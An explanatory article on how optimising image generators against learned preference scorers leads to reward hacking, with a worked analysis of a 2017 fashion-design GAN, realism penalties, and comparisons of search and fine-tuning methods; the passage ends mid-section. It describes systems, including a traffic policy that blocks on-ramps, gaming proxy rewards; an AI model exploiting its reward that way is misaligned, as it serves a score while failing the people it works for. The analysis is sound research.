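# How optimising generated outputs exploits learned preference scores, and what a realism term does about it

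## Learned preference scores, generators and realism terms

A learned preference score is a model's numerical estimate of how much people would like an image, a piece of music or a design. Researchers train the model, called a scorer, on records of what people chose when they saw several options. They use it to compare generators (the models that produce the images or music) and to pick the best of several outputs. Increasingly, they also adjust a generator, or search through its possible outputs, to maximise the score. When they adjust the generator by reinforcement learning, they usually call the scorer a reward model.

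The score only estimates true preference, meaning what the people concerned would choose if they saw the output. Under enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while people like the results less, because the optimiser has reached outputs that the scorer overrates. This is exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking. A common remedy is to add a realism term to the objective, which penalises outputs unlike reference data such as real photographs. The penalty often comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell reference data from generated outputs.

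### From choices to a score

Most scorers rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Substituting $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any real number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

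where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so a score on its own has no natural zero.

Suppose a scorer gives image A 1.2 and image B 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. If the person picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the score gap is 2.7 times as strong.

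Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this loss in *ImageReward* to train a scorer of the same name. Their annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt (the text that tells the generator what to draw). A ranking of nine images without ties gives 36 pairs, and the rankings yielded 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts in total. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They trained it on the choices of web app users, who typed their own prompts and then chose between two images or declared a tie. PickScore builds on CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one vector space, and the score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's, times a constant. A softmax turns the two images' scores into probabilities, which for two options is again the sigmoid of the difference; a tie counts as a probability of one half for each image.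 Training on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The HPS family began with *Human Preference Score* (2023), which fine-tuned CLIP on choices among two to four images and defined the score as 100 times the cosine similarity of image and prompt. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on a much larger set of 798,090 choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a larger vision-language model and added high-quality photographs to the comparisons. Its network outputs a mean and a spread for each score, where the older ones output a single number, and this reduces the effect of doubtful labels.

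Aesthetic Score, also known as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, has a different origin from the other scores, although papers often list it with them. It was trained on ratings from 1 to 10 rather than choices between pairs, and it takes only the image as input, so it can't measure whether the image fits the prompt. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography competition site, that most of the rest were outputs of an early Stable Diffusion rated by AI enthusiasts, and that one person, Christoph Schuhmann, settled the design largely by his own taste. The predictor scores 208 of 214 paintings by the French cityscape artist Edouard Cortès above 6.5, but only one of 762 by Picasso.

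A learned preference score therefore depends on whose choices it is trained on, and those choices can come from a single person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate scorer to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs, and holds out 50 pairs per user for testing. Fashion researchers have similarly used a scorer for an individual shopper.

### How a generator makes an image

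A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$ in a single pass. The discriminator receives a mixture of reference and generated images, and for each image $x$ it outputs the probability $D(x)$ that $x$ came from the reference data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell the two apart and updating the generator to raise $D(G(z))$. If training goes well, the generated images come to resemble the reference data. Small changes in $z$ then usually produce small changes in the image, which makes $z$ convenient to search over.

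What the discriminator learns is a ratio. If it sees equal numbers of reference and generated images, the best it can do is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

with $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ the densities of the two sets at $x$. A kind of image nine times as common in the reference data as among the outputs gets 0.9. So $D$ is not an absolute measure of realism, and beauty enters only in so far as it separates the two sets. If the generator later moves on to images unlike anything in either set, the discriminator's output there is extrapolation. Some variants, called critics, drop the probability and output an unbounded score.

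A diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise added to real images during training, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Many models work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. In Xu and colleagues' 40-step runs, ImageReward scores were low for every image during the first 15 steps, and good and bad results became generally distinguishable only after about 30. Flow models instead learn a velocity that carries a sample of noise along a path to an image. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of model as maps from a Gaussian to the data distribution and describes denoising as a series of decisions: the partly denoised image is the state, the next, cleaner version is the action, and the reward arrives only with the final image. This is why papers on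 the subject call a generator a "policy", written $\pi$.

### Score minus a price for realism

Nearly every method for holding a generator to realistic outputs fits one formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[S(x)\big] - \lambda\, C(\pi).$$

Here $S$ is the score, $C$ is a cost that grows as the outputs depart from the reference, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the realism term (some authors write $\eta$ or $\beta$). For a search that ends in one image, the objective simplifies to $S(x) - \lambda C(x)$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the score counts, and when $\lambda$ is very large the score has almost no influence.

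Adding a realism term makes the scale of the score matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, which is true for picking the single highest-scoring output. But doubling every score preserves the order and has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Two scorers that agree on every ranking can therefore need different values of $\lambda$, so a value from one paper is a poor guide to the right value for another scorer.

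**Searching only among a generator's outputs.** The simplest way to impose realism is to leave the generator unchanged and choose among its images. The formula needs no explicit realism term, because the penalty is zero for anything the generator can produce and infinite for everything else. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the wording of the prompt, then kept the image with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the plain model's image 71.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues picked from 64 candidates.

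How much protection this gives depends on the search method. An output that the generator makes once in 10,000 tries has about a 0.6% chance of appearing among 64 random draws, so random sampling is unlikely to find a rare, odd output that happens to score highly. But an optimiser that follows the gradient of the score through $z$ can move to values of $z$ that random sampling would almost never produce, where the generator's images may be poor.

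**Penalising departure from a reference model.** The reference model is the generator as it stood before optimisation. The usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new generator's outputs of $\log\big(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$, which is also the standard penalty in training language models on human feedback. The optimum has a closed form, which He and colleagues use to explain when exploitation sets in:

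$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{S(x)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the reference model makes a flawed image 1,000 times less often than a good one, but the scorer mistakenly rates the flawed image one point higher. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the exponential multiplies the flawed image's relative frequency by $e^5 \approx 148$, so it is still about seven times rarer than the good one. Halving the strength to $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the factor to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, which makes the flawed image about 22 times more common than the good one.

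The realism term keeps outputs close to a reference model rather than to the real world, so if that model often draws hands with six fingers, the term doesn't penalise them. He and colleagues also object that the reference model is usually mediocre, so penalising departures from it slows real improvement too.

**Penalising what a discriminator rejects.** The penalty can be $-\log D(x)$, or any other function that increases as $D(x)$ falls. If the discriminator's "real" class consists of photographs, the penalty can catch faults that the reference model has always had, which a KL penalty can't do. But the "real" class can also be the reference model's own outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) do roughly this for simulated control tasks in *Correlated Proxies*. Their discriminator separates the behaviour of the policy in training from that of the original policy, and its output estimates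 the log ratio of the two distributions. They use a discriminator because they have no closed form for the divergence they want to penalise. A discriminator penalty can therefore be nearly the same as a KL penalty, so it is worth checking a discriminator's reference data before expecting it to improve realism. The discriminator is also a learned model, with errors of its own.

### Exploitation and ordinary inaccuracy

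Laidlaw and colleagues also supply a formal definition of exploitation. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy (here, the scorer), and $J(\pi, R)$ the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R).$$

The condition is that a policy that does as well as possible on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the original policy. He et al. apply the same condition to image generators. Laidlaw et al. also require the proxy $\tilde R$ to correlate positively with the true reward $R$ on the behaviour of the original policy. Without this requirement, maximising the exact opposite of the true reward could count as hacking. Their traffic simulation illustrates both conditions. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so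 speed is a fair proxy. But a policy that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the drivers stuck on the ramps never get to work.

An earlier definition was much stricter. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy qualifies over the set of all stochastic policies, because either one of the two rewards must be constant or, as Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the result, the proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling.

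Because the threshold is the original model, a generator can be over-optimised without meeting the formal condition for reward hacking. Suppose people prefer the tuned generator to the original in 70% of comparisons halfway through training and in 55% at the end. True preference has peaked and fallen, and the later gains in score probably came from the scorer's errors, but the tuned generator still beats the original. Much of what papers report as reward hacking is of this milder sort. Measuring $R$ strictly requires people, but researchers often substitute a held-out scorer that played no part in the optimisation. In their language-model experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for $R$, and found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

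None of this is the same as a scorer being wrong now and then, which all of them are. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, keep the two apart: a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference, and hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability towards outputs that gain on the proxy and lose on the real objective. Ma and colleagues measured how often the common image scorers agree with human choices on four test sets (in per cent):

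| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Aesthetic Score | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

These figures are better than they look, partly because people also disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. On Pick-a-Pic, where Kirstain and colleagues give half points for ties and random guessing earns 56.8%, human experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) scored 68.0%, less than PickScore. Errors also tend to cancel over many images. HPSv2 disagrees with people on about a third of the HPDv3 pairs, but when Ma and colleagues used it to rank whole generators, its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking.

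Errors that cancel out across a test set no longer do so under optimisation. Imagine a scorer that ranks 1,000 images perfectly, except that it puts ten ugly ones at the top. Only about 2% of random pairs include one of the ten, so the scorer's accuracy is at least 98%, but its highest-scoring image is ugly. Test accuracy averages over all the pairs, while optimisation pushes a generator towards the highest-scoring images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can produce over-saturated colours and duplicated limbs.

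Filtering images by score is also a form of optimisation. LAION, the non-profit behind Aesthetic Score, used it to filter web images for training generators. Of the roughly 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, about 625,000, or one in 1,900, scored above 6.5. With so few images kept, the scorer's learned preferences determine which ones remain. When Taylor and colleagues ran the same scorer over the Metropolitan Museum's collection, none of the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas reached 6.

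## Designing clothes for one shopper with a discriminator penalty

In *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models*, Kang, Fang and colleagues (2017) combined a scorer, a GAN, a discriminator penalty and a number that sets the penalty's strength. They wanted to design new clothes for a particular customer as well as recommend clothes that a shop already sells. They trained everything on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and the generated images are only 128 pixels square, so the method is easy to follow from end to end.

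### A scorer built from shopping records

The scorer predicts how much user $u$ would like item $i$ from the item's product photo $X_i$:

$$x_{u,i} = \theta_u^{\top}\,\Phi(X_i).$$

A convolutional network $\Phi$, shared by all users, turns the photo into 50 numbers. Each user has their own vector $\theta_u$ of 50 numbers, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. If one entry of the network's output tracked bright colours, a shopper who buys bright clothes would end up with a large positive weight in the matching entry of $\theta_u$.

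The training loss is Bradley–Terry, $-\log\sigma(x_{u,i}-x_{u,j})$, but its data are much weaker evidence of preference than the direct comparisons people made for ImageReward and PickScore. Item $i$ is something the user reviewed on Amazon, and item $j$ is a random item the user didn't review. The method treats a review as a sign that the user bought the item and liked it. It uses no negative feedback, so even a review complaining that a shirt fell apart in the wash counts as a preference for the shirt. Item $j$ may also be something the user would have loved but never came across.

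There is also little data on each user. The main dataset, Amazon Fashion, has 64,583 users, 234,892 items and 513,367 interactions, or about eight interactions per user. It covers six categories: tops, bottoms and shoes for men and for women. Kang and colleagues withheld two interactions per user for validation and testing, which leaves about six items from which to estimate a user's 50 numbers. The fit must therefore depend heavily on what the shared network learned from other users.

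In tests, the scorer ranked a user's withheld item above an item the user had never interacted with about 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.796). Random guessing gets 0.5, and the best rival method, which took its image features from a network trained for another task, reached 0.748. The scorer's AUC may overstate its accuracy for design work, because the comparison items come from all six categories and some pairs may require no more than telling men's shoes from women's tops. The design system has to choose among garments in one category, and there is no separate accuracy figure for that.

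### The objective and the search

The GAN's generator takes a category $c$ and a code $z$ of 100 numbers, each between −1 and 1. During GAN training, the discriminator aims to output 1 for real product photos and 0 for generated ones, and its loss is the squared distance from the target. In the code that Kang and colleagues released, the design step starts only after the scorer and the GAN have finished training. From then on the networks don't change, and only $z$ does. The search looks for

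$$\max_{z\in[-1,1]^{100}}\;\theta_u^{\top}\Phi\big(\Delta G(z,c)\big)-\eta\,\big(D(G(z,c),c)-1\big)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ enlarges the image from 128 to 224 pixels, the size that the scorer accepts. This is the score minus a price for realism, with $\eta$ as the strength. An image with $D = 1$ costs nothing, one with $D = 0.5$ costs $0.25\eta$, and one with $D = 0$ costs $\eta$.

The search itself has four steps:

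1. Draw a random code $z$ and convert it to $z' = \tanh^{-1}(z)$, which can be any list of real numbers.
2. Compute how the objective would change with each entry of $z'$, working backwards through the scorer, the enlargement and the generator, and through the discriminator for the penalty.
3. Move $z'$ a little in the direction that raises the objective, and repeat.
4. Do all this from 64 random starting points and keep the result with the highest objective.

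The substitution $z = \tanh(z')$ keeps the code inside the box, because tanh only gives values between −1 and 1. It also slows the search near the boundary. The slope of tanh is $1-z^2$, so at $z = 0.99$ a step in $z'$ moves the code only a fiftieth as far as it would at $z = 0$. The search uses 64 starts because the objective has many local peaks, and a single climb stops at whichever is nearest.

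Picking the few highest-scoring designs for a user gave images that looked too much alike. The researchers instead sampled from the 64 results with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the objective, so an image that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

The same procedure can alter an existing garment. The system first finds the code whose image has the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference from the garment's photo, then optimises from there. Over 50 iterations, this changed colours, lengthened sleeves, and shortened or "distressed" trousers, with different changes for different users. The objective has no term that keeps the result close to the original, but the result stays similar because the optimisation is short and starts near the original.

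### Why the search runs through a generator

The method comes from activation maximisation, which researchers use to find out what a single neuron in an image classifier responds to. They start from a random image and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Without other constraints, this produces "fooling" images, which activate the neuron strongly but look nothing like the object it normally detects. The classifier assigns an activation to every possible grid of pixels, and almost none of those grids look like photographs. Earlier researchers tried to fix this with hand-made rules, such as blurring the image during the search.

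Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched the codes of a generator instead of the pixels:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\;\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert .$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the activation of neuron $h$, and $\lambda = 0.005$ sets a small penalty on large codes. Replacing the neuron's activation with a shopper's score gives nearly the fashion objective without its discriminator. Kang and colleagues cite it as the model for their own version, which they call "preference maximisation". A discriminator helped train the 2016 generator but was not used in the search.

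Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in the generator's input code to a range computed from the codes of real images. This crude limit improved the pictures substantially. The pictures tended to get worse as the target network's architecture differed more from that of the network whose features the generator had learned to turn back into images. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its neuron and how recognisable it was, so they could not use the activation they were maximising to judge quality, and instead chose the search settings by looking at the results.

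The fashion generator has a much narrower range because it only learned to generate product photos of clothes in a few standard poses. Kang and colleagues suggest this is why its images look realistic. This range strongly constrains the search even without the penalty, so a code for women's shoes is likely to produce something like a women's shoe whatever the value of $\eta$.

The tanh substitution gives weaker protection towards the corners of the box. If 100 numbers are drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the resulting vector nearly always has a length between 5 and 6.5, and fewer than one draw in a million is longer than 7. A corner of the box has length 10. The substitution therefore keeps each number within its training range, but the climb can still reach combinations that the generator practically never received in training.

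The discriminator penalty matters most for unusual codes, but it is also least reliable there, because the discriminator was trained on the same codes as the generator and is no longer updated. Later methods keep training the discriminator during optimisation. The penalty matters less around ordinary codes. The squared loss has the same optimal discriminator as the standard GAN loss, so if the generator matched the distribution of real photos perfectly, $D$ would be 0.5 everywhere, and the penalty would be a constant $0.25\eta$ that couldn't change which image wins. Real GANs never match it perfectly, so some signal remains, but the better the GAN, the less its own discriminator adds for the images it usually produces.

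### Designs against the catalogue

For the main comparison, Kang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials. In each, they took a user and a category and collected three images from each of four sources: random catalogue items, random GAN images, the catalogue items that scored highest for that user, and GAN images optimised with $\eta = 1$.

| Source of the images | Preference score | Inception score | Diversity |
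|---|---|---|---|
| Random catalogue items | −1.95 ± 3.8 | 6.87 | 0.56 |
| Random GAN images | −1.94 ± 3.7 | 6.81 | 0.56 |
| Best catalogue items for the user | 7.19 ± 3.2 | 7.65 | 0.54 |
| Optimised GAN images | 7.68 ± 4.1 | 7.65 | 0.53 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Diversity is one minus the average structural similarity between the returned images, so higher means more varied.

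The paper describes the step from 7.19 to 7.68 as a 6.8% improvement. That percentage means little because the score has no natural zero, and adding ten points to every garment's score would cut the improvement to under 3%. The gap of 0.49 points is easier to interpret. Under the scorer's formula, a user with an average gap would pick the new design over the catalogue item about 62% of the time, since $\sigma(0.49)\approx 0.62$. Scores vary by far more than 0.49 points between trials, but over 1,000 independent trials the standard error of the gap would be about 0.16, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

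The gap may not reflect what shoppers want, because the same scorer was used both to guide the search and to evaluate the result. If the scorer overrates a texture that the GAN can draw, the optimised designs will have that texture and the scores in the table will be just as high. The comparison does show that the optimiser works and that the GAN can draw images that score higher than the best real items in the catalogue. But those items are already extreme, since they are the top few of about 39,000 in an average category. Designs that score higher still are at or beyond the limits of what the training photos cover. The AUC of 0.796 was measured only on real items, so it doesn't show how accurate the scorer is on such designs.

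The quality column has a similar weakness. The inception score comes from another learned network, a general image classifier, and involves no comparison with real clothes. It is high when the classifier gives each image a confident label and the labels vary across the set. The first and third rows both consist of real product photos, so they can't differ in realism, yet their inception scores differ by 0.78. Random GAN images and random photos differ by only 0.06. The inception score varied much more with which garments the scorer picked than with whether the images were photographs, so the tie at 7.65 is poor evidence that the designs look as real as the catalogue.

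Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the designs on real users, and they warn that the measures of quality and diversity are limited. A study of even 50 people, each choosing between a design and the best catalogue item, would have been better evidence of true preference than the whole table.

### Turning the penalty up

They also varied $\eta$ and plotted the three measures. As $\eta$ rises, the preference score falls and the inception score improves, while diversity shows no clear change. The penalty was meant to produce this trade-off, which is the study's best evidence that the discriminator has an effect beyond that of the generator's range. But neither the text nor the tables give a result for $\eta = 0$, so there is no number for how much the designs would deteriorate without the penalty.

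They chose $\eta = 1$ for all experiments by eye from the plot, because at that value the designs beat the catalogue on preference and had similar quality. The tie in inception score is therefore partly a result of this choice, since a lower $\eta$ would have given a higher preference score and worse quality.

At $\eta = 1$ the penalty also looks small next to the score. As long as $D$ stays between its two targets of 0 and 1, the penalty can't exceed one point. Optimisation raised the average score of GAN images from −1.94 to 7.68, a gain of more than nine points. An image that the discriminator rejects outright can still win if the scorer likes it one point more than a perfectly realistic rival. (If $D$ goes below 0, the cost grows quickly, and a discriminator trained with squared loss may do that.)

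Kumar (2025), in *GAN inversion and shifting*, argues that the 2017 objective gave too much weight to preference. According to Kumar, the images contain many visual artefacts that raise the score, so the recommender predicts a liking that the shopper wouldn't have. This is plausible given the size of the penalty, though Kumar supports it with citations to earlier work rather than a test on shoppers. The paper's alternative method starts from the code of an existing garment in a pretrained GAN and searches only within a set radius of it for changes that would please several users at once. The main reported result is a preference score 16.7% above the baseline's. This is an odd measure to use after a warning about falsely high scores, because better designs and better exploitation would both raise it.

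### Asking a person at every step

A scorer's errors stay the same once its training ends, so every search for the same user will encounter them. Other researchers have searched GAN latent codes without a fixed scorer by repeatedly asking the user for feedback during the search.

Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling*, built a tool of this kind that shows the user four candidate images, each with a slider. The tool mixes the candidates' codes in proportion to the slider settings, and the generator draws the mixture as the user moves the sliders. When the user settles on a mixture, the tool records that the user preferred it to the candidates, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model for more than two options. The user can also paint over the image, erase a region or mark a part to keep, and the tool takes these edits into account when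 it produces the next candidates.

The tool uses the recorded choices to estimate how much this person would like the image at any code. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each point a predicted value and an uncertainty. The uncertainty is larger far from the points the person has already judged. The tool then picks new candidates by Bayesian optimisation, choosing the points where another answer from the person looks most useful.

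One common rule is to show the image with the highest value of $\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the predicted rating, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty (not the sigmoid), and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. *Bayesian Optimization for real-time, automatic design of face stimuli in human-centred research* (da Costa, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule in a similar system. Suppose $\kappa = 1$, image A has a predicted rating of 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and image B has 6 with an uncertainty of 2. The rule shows B, because its total is 8 and A's is 7.5. If B turns out to be a distorted face and the person rates it 2, the model lowers its predictions for B and nearby points, and the search moves elsewhere. The Gaussian process is also a learned scorer, and this rule favours points that it might be overrating. But each such point takes only one question to check,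 and the answer corrects the estimate. The fashion search gets no such answer, so if its scorer overrates a distorted image, that image can be chosen as the final design.

da Costa and colleagues tested their system on a task with a known right answer. Thirty people each supplied a photo of their own face, and a GAN produced versions that varied along two axes, age and emotion, each running from −2 to 2. People rated how closely each version resembled the original photo, from 0 to 10. The first five versions were random and the optimiser chose the next 20. The median best point was at −0.04 for emotion and −0.06 for age, very close to the unaltered photo at zero. This shows that 25 answers can locate a person's optimum in a small space, although the people were judging resemblance and not what they liked.

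The system had no discriminator in its objective. Limits on the two axes kept the search near ordinary faces, but images at the extremes were still sometimes distorted. A person's ratings can penalise distortion as a realism term would, without adding anything to the objective, but only if that person notices the distortion and dislikes it.

Chong and colleagues point out that human answers are slow and not always consistent. Their generators use codes of around 512 numbers, so each round lets the user explore a family of mixtures with sliders instead of rating one image. In their user studies, people got closer to a reference image with the sliders than with iGAN, an earlier tool in which they had to draw what they wanted. But the fashion search makes 64 separate climbs and needs a score at every step. At 50 steps each, one design requires 3,200 scores, far more than any shopper would give.

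## How an optimiser finds the errors of a scorer

A search can find a scorer's errors in three ways. It can pick an image whose score is high partly by luck, move to images unlike the scorer's training data, or make tiny changes that raise the score and do nothing else. The three ways differ in the harm they cause and in which kinds of search can use them.

### Picking the luckiest error

Let $Q$ be an image's true quality and $E$ the scorer's error on it, so that the score is $S = Q + E$. Suppose $Q$ and $E$ are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 images has an expected score of $1.41 \times 2.51 \approx 3.55$. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each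 makes up half of any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The winning image therefore has an expected quality of about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its expected score is error. The image is still far better than a random one, whose expected quality is 0. Picking from more images raises the expected quality further. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has an expected score of 5.45 and an expected quality of 2.72.

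This result depends on the errors having no rare, very large values. Suppose the scorer also adds 10 points to one image in 1,000, whatever its quality. A sample of 100 images has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such image, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring image is 1.61. With 1,000 images, the chance rises to 63% and the expected quality drops to 0.97. Selecting from the larger sample now gives a worse image on average, even though every candidate comes from the unmodified generator.

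### Leaving the training data

A search that adjusts the generator or its input can find outputs that random sampling doesn't produce. The scorer's errors on these outputs can grow with distance from its training data, and are no longer just scatter around the truth.

Suppose people's liking for an image depends on its colour saturation $s$ as $3s - s^2$, which peaks at $s = 1.5$, and that the training images are spread evenly over $s$ from 0 to 1. The best-fitting straight line is $2s + \tfrac{1}{6}$. Within the training range, the line is never wrong by more than 0.17. At $s = 3$ it predicts 6.17, although true liking has fallen back to 0. A search that follows the line goes past the peak because the predicted score keeps rising at the same rate.

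A real scorer is a neural network rather than a straight line, but its training loss also depends only on the images in the training set, so training doesn't correct its errors on other images. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) say exploitation happens because optimisation makes the generator produce images that it normally wouldn't, and the scorer is unreliable on them. As a result, true preference rises and then falls, a pattern researchers have also charted for language models.

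### Small changes that raise the score

A 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, and moving any one of them across its whole range changes the score by only 0.001. If every number moves by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction raises the score, and the effects add up, then the score rises by $786{,}432 \times 0.001/255 \approx 3.1$ points. The image looks the same as before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.0035. The scorer's gradient gives the right direction for every number, which makes the change nearly 900 times as effective as a random one.

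Researchers first studied such changes in image classifiers, under the name of adversarial attacks. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that exploitation by image generators is a form of the same thing. They define the sharpness of a scorer $r$ as the average drop in score under the worst small change $\epsilon$ to an image:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

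They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximise HPSv2, and tracked sharpness alongside two held-out scorers. Sharpness correlated negatively with both held-out scores (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). All three were changing over the same training run, so the correlations alone don't show that sharp directions caused the held-out scores to fall.

Their remedy provides better evidence. It leaves the scorer unchanged and trains the generator on approximately the lowest score under small perturbations of both the image and the generator's weights. Without the remedy, AlignProp, one of the methods they tested, raised the HPSv2 score on one benchmark from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With it, the two scores reached 32.02 and 21.53. Both improved once training stopped rewarding the sharp directions, which suggests that those directions had been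 misleading the training.

### What each search method can reach

Best-of-n sampling draws n images from the unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest score. It can make any kind of image at most n times as common, because each draw has only the original chance of producing it. Zhai and colleagues ran it with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 prompts, each naming an animal. The mean Aesthetic Score rose from 5.37 for single images to 6.04 for the best of 30 and 6.11 for the best of 50. Normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.33 would give almost exactly these gains, so further sampling would add very little.

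Noise optimisation also leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but searches for noise that leads to a higher-scoring image. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) follows the scorer's gradient, as the fashion search through GAN codes did, but works backwards through all the denoising steps instead of a single pass. It can also adjust the fresh noise that the sampler adds along the way. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, 50 rounds took about five minutes per image and raised the mean Aesthetic Score to 9.04, which is 11 standard deviations above the mean for single images. If scores were normally distributed that far from the mean, random sampling would need about $10^{28}$ images to find one that scored as high.

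ReFL and DRaFT use the gradient to update the generator's weights instead. The update affects every later image, so a scorer error exploited during training on one prompt can spread to others. According to *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026), ReFL maximises the score of a finished image predicted in roughly one step, while DRaFT scores the fully denoised image to avoid the inaccuracy of that prediction. To save memory, DRaFT computes the gradient through only part of the denoising, often just the last one or two steps. Those steps mainly add fine detail, but the generator uses the updated weights at every step. Like DNO, both methods need a scorer with a usable gradient.

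Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses only the scores. In DDPO, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_0$ the finished image and $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ the probability of a denoising step. Each round generates a batch of images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

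Flow-GRPO combines this with GRPO, a method from language-model training. GRPO generates several images for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. He and colleagues use the same formula. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 become −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. If the differences between the scores were a hundred times smaller, the results would be the same. So when all the images for a prompt are about equally good, small errors in the scorer can decide which ones the update favours.

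Clipping limits how much the objective rewards changing a step's probability within one update. A single round can only reinforce what the generator already produces, as with best-of-n, but the next round samples from the changed generator. If each round doubles the frequency of some odd kind of image, 20 rounds make it about a million times as common. Policy-gradient training can therefore move the generator far from the original model without using the scorer's gradient.

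### Do gradient methods exploit scorers more readily?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, hypothesised that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. Hong and colleagues also report this as a hypothesis.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using 1.5 million prompts. Raters compared the policy-gradient model's images with those of each competing model on 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. The scores below are for prompts from DiffusionDB, which collects prompts from real users.

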